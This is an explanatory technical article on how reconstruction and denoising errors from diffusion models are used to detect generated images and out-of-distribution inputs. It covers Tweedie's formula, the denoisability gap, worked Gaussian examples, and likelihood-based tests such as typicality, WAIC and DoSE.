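# Detecting Images from Diffusion Models by Reconstruction Error and Denoising Error

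## How diffusion models make images and how an image is reconstructed

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Developers add random noise to a large collection of images and train a neural network to estimate the noise they added. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, producing a new image that resembles the collection. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, using ideas from thermodynamics. It drew wide attention after Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used it to generate images that matched or beat those of most other generative models. The text-to-image systems Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are diffusion models.

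The same network can rebuild an existing image. A tester adds noise to the image, runs the model to remove the noise, and measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the result and the original. Researchers use this error to detect both images outside the distribution of the model's training data and images that a diffusion model made.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

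The forward chain turns a clean image x_0, represented as a list of pixel values, into noise, and x_t is the image after t steps. Each step shrinks the current values slightly and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve. The result of each step depends only on the image just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised the variance of the added noise evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

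A sum of independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, so nobody has to walk through the chain step by step. One formula reaches any noise level directly:

x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 - a_t) e

Here e is standard Gaussian noise the same size as the image, and a_t is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues write a_t as an alpha with a bar, but many later papers drop the bar. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise a weight of about 0.32 after 100 steps. After 500 steps the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and after 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01. The index t therefore indicates the noise level.

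The reverse chain goes from noise back to an image. When the forward steps are small, each reverse step is also close to a Gaussian draw, and the network only has to supply its mean. This network, the denoiser e_theta(x_t, t), takes a noisy image and its noise level and estimates the noise. Each reverse step subtracts a small share of that estimate and rescales the image. All but the last step also add a little fresh noise.

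Training needs no chain at all. The developer draws an image, a noise level and a noise sample at random, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the denoiser to reduce the loss

|| e - e_theta(sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 - a_t) e, t) ||^2

which is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, summed over all pixels and averaged over many draws. Ho and colleagues derived it from a bound on the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an image. The bound splits into one term per noise level, and almost every term is this squared error times a weight. They then dropped the weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this improved the FID (a distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The likelihood bound became slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70. The simpler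 loss puts less emphasis on nearly clean images and more on heavily noisy ones, so the usual denoiser is a product of training for good pictures more than for exact probabilities.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because the mixing formula can run the other way:

predicted x_0 = (x_t - sqrt(1 - a_t) e_theta(x_t, t)) / sqrt(a_t)

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) uses this to show that minimising the error in the noise also minimises the error in the clean image. For a single test image, however, the squared error in the clean image equals the squared error in the noise times (1 - a_t)/a_t, which is about 0.11 at step 100 and about 12 at step 500 of the schedule above. A reported denoising error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two errors it is and at what noise level it was measured.

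### A sampler without randomness

The reverse chain of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at almost every step, so the same starting noise can lead to very different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on the mixture of image and noise at each level, not on the path between levels. Many different chains share those mixtures, so one denoiser works for all of them. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that a network from ordinary training can therefore be used with these other chains without retraining.

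One member of this family adds no fresh noise. This is the DDIM sampler, after the initials of the paper's title. At each step it computes the predicted clean image and mixes it again, at the next lower noise level, with the same noise estimate:

x_(t-1) = sqrt(a_(t-1)) (predicted x_0) + sqrt(1 - a_(t-1)) e_theta(x_t, t)

Nothing in the formula is random, so the starting noise alone determines the final image. The sampler can also skip noise levels. Song and colleagues made images in 20 to 100 steps that were comparable in quality to images made in 1,000.

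A sampling path without randomness can be followed in both directions. DDIM inversion starts from an image and runs the sampler backward to the noise that would generate it. Each backward step is an approximation, and the errors accumulate, as *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) notes. Inversion can also stop before it reaches pure noise. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) includes sequences in which a real photograph is partly inverted and then reconstructed. At small and intermediate depths, the picture keeps its content while traces of the diffusion process gradually appear in it.

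### Diffusion on a compressed code

Running a denoiser on every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report that training the most powerful pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. Much of that computation goes into fine detail that people barely perceive.

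Their remedy was an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses an image x into a smaller array z, the latent code, and a decoder network that turns z back into an image. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces this old idea to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. If the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. Rombach and colleagues compared factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. They trained the autoencoder first, with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss that together discourage blur. Then they trained a diffusion model on the codes, using the same noise-prediction loss with z in place of x.

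To make an image, a latent diffusion model denoises a random code and passes the result through a decoder once. Every image from such a model has therefore come out of a decoder, unlike a camera photograph. Several generators can share one autoencoder, as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 do, because it needs training only once. Newer generators often replace the chain of noising steps with flow matching, which learns a continuous path from noise to data. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats flow matching as one of three views of diffusion, alongside the likelihood bound and the score function (the gradient of the log density of noisy data).

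### Four routes from an image to its reconstruction

The simplest way to reconstruct an image is to mix it with random noise up to a chosen level and run the reverse chain from there. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, describe the noise as a bottleneck whose width the tester controls. An ordinary autoencoder has a fixed bottleneck, the size of its code. It reconstructs even familiar images badly if the code is too small, and reconstructs everything well if the code is too large. A single trained diffusion model covers the whole range of widths. A little noise leaves most of the image intact, while full noise erases it, so the model draws an unrelated picture. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same image give different reconstructions.

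Another way to reconstruct an image is to invert a deterministic sampler and run it again. In *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) use DDIM inversion to map the image to noise, regenerate an image from that noise, and take the absolute difference between the two images at each pixel. By default they use 20 steps in each direction, or about 40 denoiser evaluations per reconstruction.

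A tester can also denoise in one step, by adding noise at one level, running the denoiser once, and comparing either the predicted noise with the true noise or the predicted clean image with the original. The difference is the denoising error. The detector LaRE2 does this on the latent code, and *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes its single-step error as an efficient proxy for the full loop.

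The reconstruction method that needs the least computation skips the diffusion process. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) pass the image through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model and measure how much it changes. The method needs the autoencoder's weights but not the denoiser's. It cannot be used for models that work directly on pixels, because they have no autoencoder.

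### Two questions, two opposite expectations

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks whether a new image comes from the same source as a model's training images. The test relies on the model reconstructing familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high reconstruction error counts as evidence that the image comes from a different source. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, which should reconstruct a picture of a house number poorly.

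In these tests, a low reconstruction error is evidence that a diffusion model made the image. Wang and colleagues reason that a generated image and its reconstruction should lie close together because both belong to the set of images that the model can produce. A real photograph lies near that set but outside it, while its reconstruction lies inside, so the two differ more. Ricker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the autoencoder. Its decoder can only produce images of a restricted kind, so it reconstructs a photograph as the nearest image of that kind.

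A real portrait of a celebrity is therefore expected to have low error in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test and high error in the test for generated images. These expectations are compatible because the first test compares the portrait with an image of a house number and the second compares it with a synthetic portrait. Real and synthetic portraits differ much less than portraits and house numbers do, so the gap in error should be smaller in the second test. Either expectation can fail, partly because plain images are easy to reconstruct whatever their origin.

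In an OOD test, the tester chooses the model and its training data, but someone looking for generated images seldom knows which generator to suspect. Ricker and colleagues therefore reconstruct each image with three autoencoders and keep the smallest error.

### Measuring the error and judging the detector

The tester still has to choose a distance. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, and it corresponds poorly to what people notice. Blurring an image, for example, changes its look a great deal and its squared error only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out. They proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead. It feeds both images to an image classifier and records the internal activations f_l at several layers l, scaled to unit length at each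 position. The distance between images x and y is

d(x, y) = sum over layers l of the average over positions of || w_l (f_l(x) - f_l(y)) ||^2

where the weights w_l come from a fit to human judgements of similarity. Even without that fit, classifier features agreed with people's choices 67 to 69 percent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests, against 63 percent for squared pixel distance and 74 percent for people's agreement with one another.

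Whatever the distance, the detector ends with one number per image, its detector score, and compares it with a threshold. For generated images the score can simply be the error with its sign changed, so that a higher score means a more suspicious image. Three measures describe how well such a score separates the classes:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means a reversed score, one that ranks the classes the wrong way round.
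- AP (average precision) comes from walking down the list from the most suspicious image. At each generated image one notes the share of generated images so far, and AP is the mean of these shares. With equal numbers of real and generated images, chance gives about 0.5.
- TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5 percent false positive rate) is the share of generated images that the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones.

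In an OOD test the foreign images take the place of the generated ones.

AUROC and AP summarise the whole ranking, while the TPR depends only on its top, so they can differ widely. For example, a detector might rank 100 generated and 100 real images from most to least suspicious, with 40 generated images first, then 10 real, 60 generated and 90 real. Its AUROC is 0.94 and its AP is 0.92. But if it may flag at most 5 percent of the real images, the threshold has to fall within the block of 10 real images, so the detector catches only 40 of the 100 generated ones.

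Ricker and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested an existing detector, a linear classifier on features from the pre-trained network CLIP, on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its AP was 0.835, but its TPR at 5% FPR was 0.416. They consider the TPR a better guide to practical use, where only a limited rate of false alarms is tolerable. Even a 5% FPR is high, since it would wrongly flag 50,000 images on a website with a million genuine photographs.

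## What the denoising error measures

A denoising error can be low either because the image resembles the model's training images or simply because it is so plain that almost any denoiser would recover it. The mathematics of a perfect denoiser shows how these causes add up, and when an unfamiliar image is easy enough to denoise that its error is still low.

### The best denoiser returns an average

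Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The denoiser has to output a single image, and training penalises the squared distance between that output and the true clean image. The output with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the clean images compatible with the noisy one, each weighted by its probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean and write it E[x_0 | x_t]. For any output g,

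E[ ||x_0 - g||^2 | x_t ] = V(x_t) + || E[x_0 | x_t] - g ||^2

V(x_t) is the variance of the clean image given x_t, summed over all pixels. V does not depend on g, and the other term is zero when g is the posterior mean. Even a perfect denoiser therefore makes errors, and its average error is the average of V. That average is small when noisy images nearly determine the clean ones.

An average of sharp images is usually not sharp. If a noisy portrait could show a face turned left or right, the posterior mean is a blend of the two. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives this as the reason one-step predictions look blurry, especially at high noise levels.

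The average also depends on which images count as possible. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, wrote out this average for Gaussian noise. Each clean point near the noisy one contributes in proportion to its density in the data, and more noise widens the neighbourhood. If the training images were the only possible images, a perfect denoiser would return a blend of them. At low noise it would return the closest one, a limit that *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) calls the nearest neighbour denoiser. Such a network could do little more than reproduce its training set. In what follows, a perfect denoiser means one that is optimal for the whole population from which the training images came.

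### Tweedie's formula

The posterior mean can also be computed from the density of the noisy images alone. Let p_t be that density at noise level t. Tweedie's formula is

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1 - a_t) grad log p_t(x_t)) / sqrt(a_t)

The gradient in it is the score function, which points towards regions where noisy images are more common. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, a paper on out-of-distribution detection, derive the formula in a few lines. The density p_t is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each shrunken clean image sqrt(a_t) x_0. Differentiating a bump at x_t multiplies it by -(x_t - sqrt(a_t) x_0)/(1 - a_t). Averaging over all clean images and dividing by p_t(x_t) gives

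grad log p_t(x_t) = -(x_t - sqrt(a_t) E[x_0 | x_t]) / (1 - a_t)

and solving for the posterior mean gives Tweedie's formula. Combined with the conversion between noise and clean image from the previous section, it also shows that the best noise estimate is -sqrt(1 - a_t) grad log p_t(x_t). A denoiser that predicts noise is thus an estimate of the score function, up to a sign and a scale that depend only on the noise level.

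The covariance of the clean images compatible with x_t equals the derivative of the perfect denoiser's output with respect to x_t, times (1 - a_t)/sqrt(a_t). Javid and colleagues attribute this identity to Koichi Miyasawa. If a small change in the noisy image greatly alters the output, the clean image is uncertain and V is large. The tester can therefore use the derivative to estimate the expected error without the clean image. The DUO detector combines the error with a related measure of sensitivity taken inside the network.

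According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Herbert Robbins published the formula in 1956, crediting it to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) traces it to an earlier source, which credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

### From denoising autoencoders to diffusion models

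A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to recover a clean input from a corrupted one. The denoiser of a diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder, except that a single network handles many noise levels. Researchers were training denoising autoencoders by 2008, when it was unclear what they learn about their data. That year, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed that the reconstruction error behaves like an energy, low for plausible inputs and high for all others. Out-of-distribution tests based on reconstruction use much the same idea.

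Training a network directly on the score function requires the true score as a target, which is unknown for photographs. Aapo Hyvärinen's score matching, from 2005, avoids this target but requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large inputs. In 2011, Pascal Vincent added Gaussian noise of variance s^2 to each clean input x and used the score of the noise alone as the target. For a noisy input y, this is (x - y)/s^2, which the trainer can compute because the trainer added the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that this objective has the same minimiser as matching the true score of the noisy data, so a network that learns to remove noise also learns that score. The noise also spreads the density over the whole space of pixel values. Without it, photographs may fill only a thin sheet in that space, where the score function may not even exist.

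Vincent's result held for autoencoders of a particular form. Alain and Bengio extended it to any sufficiently flexible network trained with a small amount of Gaussian noise. If r(x) is the network's output for a point x, then

r(x) - x ≈ s^2 grad log p(x)

The reconstruction error for a point without added noise is therefore proportional to the steepness of the log density, which is zero at a peak but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. Alain and Bengio demonstrated this by training a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral and drawing r(x) - x as arrows across the plane. The arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank almost to nothing on the arms. They also shrank halfway between two arms, because that is where they switch from pointing at one arm to pointing at the other. Points there had a low reconstruction error even though the region contained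 no data. Alain and Bengio concluded that the error is not an energy, contrary to Ranzato's proposal.

Their result does not cover locations that training never reached. They warn that with too little noise, the network receives no examples far from the data, and its outputs there can be arbitrary. With too much noise, it learns a blurred version of the density. The first problem matters for detection because a foreign image may well lie where the training noise rarely placed examples.

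Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, removed the restriction to small Gaussian noise and turned the autoencoder into a generator. Their network learns the whole distribution of clean inputs given a corrupted one, instead of only the mean. To generate data, they corrupt an input, draw a clean version from the learned distribution, and repeat the process with the result. They proved that the distribution of samples from this Markov chain converges to the data distribution as the training set grows, if the network's estimates converge to the true conditional distribution and the chain can reach every region without getting trapped.

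Bengio and colleagues also explained why modest corruption makes learning easier. The data may form many clusters, but only a few lie near any one corrupted point, so the distribution of possible originals is often close to having a single peak. Ho and colleagues rely on this when they draw each small reverse step from a Gaussian. Their chain starts from pure noise and runs once through falling noise levels, while the chain of Bengio and colleagues can start anywhere and repeats the same kind of corruption.

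### How denoising errors bound the likelihood

The weights that Ho and colleagues dropped from the likelihood bound come from a comparison of two Gaussians at each noise level. Given a clean image x_0 and its noisy version x_t, the previous image in the forward chain, x_(t-1), follows a known Gaussian distribution. The reverse chain uses a Gaussian with its mean computed from the denoiser's output. If the variances are equal, the divergence between the two Gaussians is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Each mean is a fixed mixture of x_t and a clean image, which is the true one in the forward chain and the predicted one in the reverse chain. The x_t parts cancel, leaving the error in the clean image:

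-log p(x_0) <= L_prior + L_last + sum over t from 2 of (1/2)(SNR_(t-1) - SNR_t) E|| x_0 - predicted x_0 ||^2

*Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) describes noise levels with the signal-to-noise ratio SNR_t, which is a_t/(1 - a_t). L_prior is the divergence between the fully noised image and pure noise, and is negligible under a suitable schedule. L_last covers the final step to the clean image.

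When the likelihood bound is written in terms of the noise error, the weight at step t is (1/2)(SNR_(t-1)/SNR_t - 1). Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, this weight is about 0.6 at step 2, 0.09 at step 10, 0.01 at step 100 and 0.006 at step 500. A detector that averages the noise errors evenly can therefore rank images differently from one that uses the likelihood bound. The spacing of the steps matters much less than the weighting. *Variational Flow Models* (2024) reports that, in the limit of infinitely many steps, the bound depends on the noise schedule only through the signal-to-noise ratios at its two ends.

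A low weighted sum of denoising errors guarantees that the model assigns the image a high likelihood, but a high sum does not prove a low likelihood, because the bound it gives may be loose. A single denoising error is one term of the sum and does not guarantee a high likelihood by itself. Even an exact likelihood can be higher for images unlike the training data than for images that resemble it.

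*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) proves that the learned density differs from the true one by at most the denoiser's excess error, integrated over noise levels. The excess is how much larger the denoiser's error is than that of the best possible denoiser, so learning the density amounts to denoising optimally at every level. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) also builds a bound from the smallest achievable errors and relates it to the standard bound. However, measuring the error on a single image gives the sum of the excess and the unavoidable part V. Nobody can subtract V for photographs, because their optimal denoiser is unknown.

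### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Graham and colleagues treat the added noise as an adjustable bottleneck. A simple model of what passes through it treats an image as a sum of patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine grain. The strength of each pattern varies across the data as a Gaussian with variance v. If the noise has variance n, the best denoiser multiplies the observed strength by v/(v + n), and the remaining error is vn/(v + n).

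For noise of variance 1 and a strong pattern with v = 100, the factor is 0.99. The pattern passes through almost unchanged, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the noise. For a weak pattern with v = 0.01, the factor is about 0.01, so the denoiser discards almost all of its input and outputs roughly the average.

In photographs, broad patterns vary much more than fine ones, so a little noise hides only fine detail. The error then depends on how well the denoiser fills in texture and edges. Heavy noise hides everything except the coarse layout, and the denoiser has to fill in the rest with what is typical of its training data. When no trace of the input is left, a one-step prediction is the mean of the training images, and the error is the image's distance from that mean.

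Very low and very high noise levels both work poorly for testing an image, and the useful range between them depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. AnoDDPM, an earlier detector, used one noise level tuned to each dataset. Graham and colleagues use many levels to avoid that tuning.

The size of the error also depends on how the image is reconstructed. Applying the denoiser once gives the average of the compatible images, while running a full random reverse chain gives one of them, which is sharper but on average further from the original. With a perfect model and a familiar image, the original and the full reconstruction are independent draws from the same distribution of compatible images, so their expected squared distance is twice V. Thresholds set for one-step errors therefore do not apply to full reconstructions.

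### Why foreign images can have the lower error

Javid and colleagues prove a formula for the average difference in error between foreign and familiar images. Let p be the distribution of the familiar images, with best denoiser D_p, and let q be the distribution of the foreign ones, with best denoiser D_q. The tester has only D_p. For a foreign image the error splits into two parts:

x_0 - D_p(x_t) = (x_0 - D_q(x_t)) + (D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t))

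Squaring this produces a cross term, which averages to zero because D_q(x_t) is the mean of the foreign images compatible with x_t. The average error on foreign images is then V_q, the smallest that any denoiser could achieve on them, plus the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. On familiar images the average error is V_p. Subtracting gives Proposition 1 of the DUO paper:

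error(q) - error(p) = (V_q - V_p) + E_q || D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t) ||^2

Javid and colleagues call V_q - V_p the denoisability gap. It is negative when the foreign images are easier to denoise. The mismatch term is never negative, and by Tweedie's formula it equals (1 - a_t)^2/a_t times the average squared distance between the score functions of p_t and q_t. An out-of-distribution test requires the sum of the gap and the mismatch term to be positive. If the gap is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch term, the sum is negative and the detector score is reversed on average.

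The formula assumes a perfect denoiser, so a reversed score does not necessarily mean the denoiser was poorly trained, and longer training would not fix it. Javid and colleagues also tested the formula with real networks. Their familiar images were small photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and their foreign images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They used a separate denoiser trained on house numbers to approximate D_q.

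House numbers were much easier to denoise than photographs. The mismatch offset only 18 to 51 percent of that advantage, so house numbers had the lower error even with a denoiser trained on photographs. The two estimated terms summed to within 1.3 percent of the observed gap at low noise and within 8.3 percent at all levels tested. These two pairs were the most strongly reversed in the benchmark, so the results show what caused the reversal in those cases but not how common it is.

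### A worked example with one pixel

In one dimension, let x_t = x + e, where the noise e has variance 1 and the familiar data x follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variance of x_t comes from the data, so the best denoiser is D_p(x_t) = x_t/2. It removes half of the noise and, unavoidably, half of the signal. Averaged over the noise, the squared error for a given x is x^2/4 + 1/4.

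For familiar data the average of x^2 is 1, and the error is 0.5. Foreign data from N(0, 0.25) cluster more tightly around zero, and their error is lower, at 0.25/4 + 1/4 = 0.3125. The best denoiser for these foreign data is x_t/5, with an error of 0.2, so the denoisability gap is 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3. The two denoisers differ by 0.3 x_t, and x_t has variance 1.25, so the mismatch is 0.09 times 1.25, or 0.1125. The gap and the mismatch add up to -0.1875, which is the difference between the foreign and familiar errors. Foreign data with variance 4 have a higher error than familiar data, as the test requires.

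| Data | Best possible error | Denoisability gap | Mismatch | Error under the familiar denoiser | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, N(0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Foreign, N(0, 0.25) | 0.2 | -0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.3125 | -0.1875 |
| Foreign, N(0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Changing the noise level does not change which data has the larger error. With noise variance n and foreign variance v, the foreign error minus the familiar error is (n/(1 + n))^2 (v - 1), which has the same sign for every n. At n = 0.01 the errors are almost identical, 0.0099 for familiar data and 0.0098 for the tighter foreign data (v = 0.25). At n = 100 they are 0.99 and 0.25. At n = 1, running a full random reverse chain instead of one step adds 0.5 to both errors, so the gap stays at -0.1875.

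The reversal gets worse with more pixels. The AUROC of the error as an out-of-distribution score is the probability that a random foreign value has a higher error than a random familiar one. For foreign values from N(0, 0.25), this is 0.30. If each image has ten independent pixels of this kind, the AUROC falls to 0.02. The error then separates foreign from familiar images almost perfectly, but the images with high errors are the familiar ones, so flagging high errors picks out the wrong group.

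Javid and colleagues work out the same Gaussian case for any number of pixels. The gap is negative whenever the foreign data vary no more than the familiar data in any direction and less in at least one. If the foreign data have the same amount of variation but in rotated directions, the gap is zero or positive. Reconstruction error is therefore good at detecting images that vary in ways the training images do not, but it cannot detect images that merely vary less.

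### What a low error means for a generated image

A test for generated images uses a generator's denoiser, and the generator's own output serves as the familiar data. If the denoiser is optimal for that output, its average error on photographs exceeds its average error on generated images by the mismatch plus the difference in how easy the two kinds of image are to denoise. If the generated images are also smoother than photographs, both terms help the detector.

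The mismatch between the denoiser and real photographs shrinks as the generator's output becomes more like them, and it would be zero for a perfect generator. The errors of real and generated images would then differ only because some images are easier to denoise, and that difference depends on which pictures the tester compares. A photograph of a clear sky has a low error, and a generated picture of dense foliage can have a high one. If a different generator made the suspect image, the denoiser is mismatched to both the generated images and the photographs, and the formula no longer determines which class has the higher error.

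Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *FIND* that the denoising error measures how well a mixture of Gaussians can fit a distribution of images, and they doubt that it has much to do with any particular diffusion model. They argue that generated images should be easier to fit because a sampler with finitely many steps produces a mixture with fewer components. Adding Gaussian noise to photographs smooths their distribution, which should also make it easier to fit. They therefore trained a classifier on photographs, generated images, and noisy photographs labelled as generated. Without reconstructing any images, the classifier improved on existing detectors by 11.7 percent on GenImage, a large benchmark of real and generated images.

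That result shows that a detector can do without the reconstruction error, but it does not establish what the denoising error measures. Li and colleagues assumed that the number of components is small and did not measure it. A distribution can also be easy to fit while its images are hard to denoise. Recovering an image from x_t is equivalent to recovering the noise the tester added, and any noise already in the image makes this harder. In the one-pixel example, adding noise of variance 1 to data from N(0, 0.25) raises the best possible error from 0.2 to 0.56. Noisy photographs may therefore resemble generated images in the sense Li and colleagues propose and still have a higher denoising error than the photographs they came from.

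## Tests based on likelihood

A weighted sum of denoising errors bounds the likelihood of an image, so a tester with a diffusion model could flag images with low likelihood instead of judging individual errors. Christopher Bishop proposed a similar test in 1994. He suggested fitting a density to a neural network's training inputs and distrusting the network on any new input whose density fell below a threshold. Researchers still suggested this at a conference panel in 2017, but a year later two groups found that the test fails even on images that people easily tell apart.

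### House numbers with a higher likelihood than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, worked mainly with a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers of the same length, which training pushes towards Gaussian noise. Because the network is invertible, the density of any image has an exact formula:

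log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det df/dx|

Here p_z is the Gaussian density, and the last term measures how much the network stretches space around x.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

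The reversal also appeared when the flow was trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) with house numbers as the foreign images, and when it was trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) with handwritten digits (MNIST) as the foreign images. It also occurred in a variational autoencoder and in an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. It lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not remove it. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported it independently. In that paper's test, using the likelihood of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.075.

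The fault depends on which dataset is the familiar one. A flow trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower likelihood, as Bishop's test requires. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less. If p is the model, p* the familiar data and q the foreign data, and both datasets have the same mean, the average log likelihoods differ by roughly

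E_q[log p(x)] - E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ (1/2) Tr(H (Cov_q - Cov_p*))

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean, the Cov terms are covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Around a peak the log density curves downwards, so the dataset with less variance scores higher.

For a simplified flow that stretches space equally around every image, the formula predicts higher likelihood for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, whatever the network's parameters. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, and confirmed that making images greyer raises their likelihood. They acknowledge that the formula is a crude approximation, and the argument that its prediction holds for any parameters does not extend to the full flow.

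### Why the densest image is not typical

In high dimensions, random samples almost never land where the density is highest. If a coin shows heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so nearly every run has roughly 60 heads, and a run of 100 heads would suggest a different coin.

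A Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions of variance 1 behaves the same way. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 units away. This is because a draw's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each, which puts the distance close to sqrt(3,072). If the centre is a uniformly grey picture, the model will in practice never generate anything like it.

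Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M images, the detector score is

| (1/M) sum over m of (-log p(x_m)) - H |

where H is the average of -log p over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches of held-out familiar images and took the value that 99 percent of these batches stayed below.

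With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1 percent of batches from CIFAR-10 itself. But even with batches of 150 images, it flagged only about 20 percent of those from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs. With a flow trained on the faces in CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no threshold could separate them.

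Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the same reasoning to several quantities at once. Their method, DoSE, computes statistics T_1(x) to T_k(x) from the model. For a flow these can be the log likelihood and its two parts. The tester then fits a second, much simpler density q to these numbers over the familiar images and uses

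score(x) = q(T_1(x), ..., T_k(x))

A low score means that the combination is rare among familiar images, even if the likelihood itself is high.

Choi and colleagues tried a different repair, based on disagreement between models. They trained five flows from different random starts and computed the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion,

WAIC(x) = E_theta[log p_theta(x)] - Var_theta[log p_theta(x)]

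where the mean and variance run over the five models. The variance should penalise images whose likelihood depends on the accidents of training. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 to 1.00. This puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a simulation with a Gaussian the WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2019.

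Graham and colleagues later trained their own flows and compared all four scores on single images. The first dataset in each pair is the familiar one, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.061 | 0.523 | 0.059 | 0.990 |
| WAIC | 0.060 | 0.525 | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| Typicality | 0.886 | 0.403 | 0.888 | 0.971 |
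| DoSE | 0.964 | 0.546 | 0.994 | 0.989 |

WAIC made no difference in this comparison. Typicality corrected the reversal, though flipping the sign of the likelihood would have scored higher on the first pair, at 0.939. A tester cannot rely on flipping the sign, because that would ruin the results in the last column. DoSE was the best of the four, but none of them could distinguish faces from CIFAR-10 photographs.

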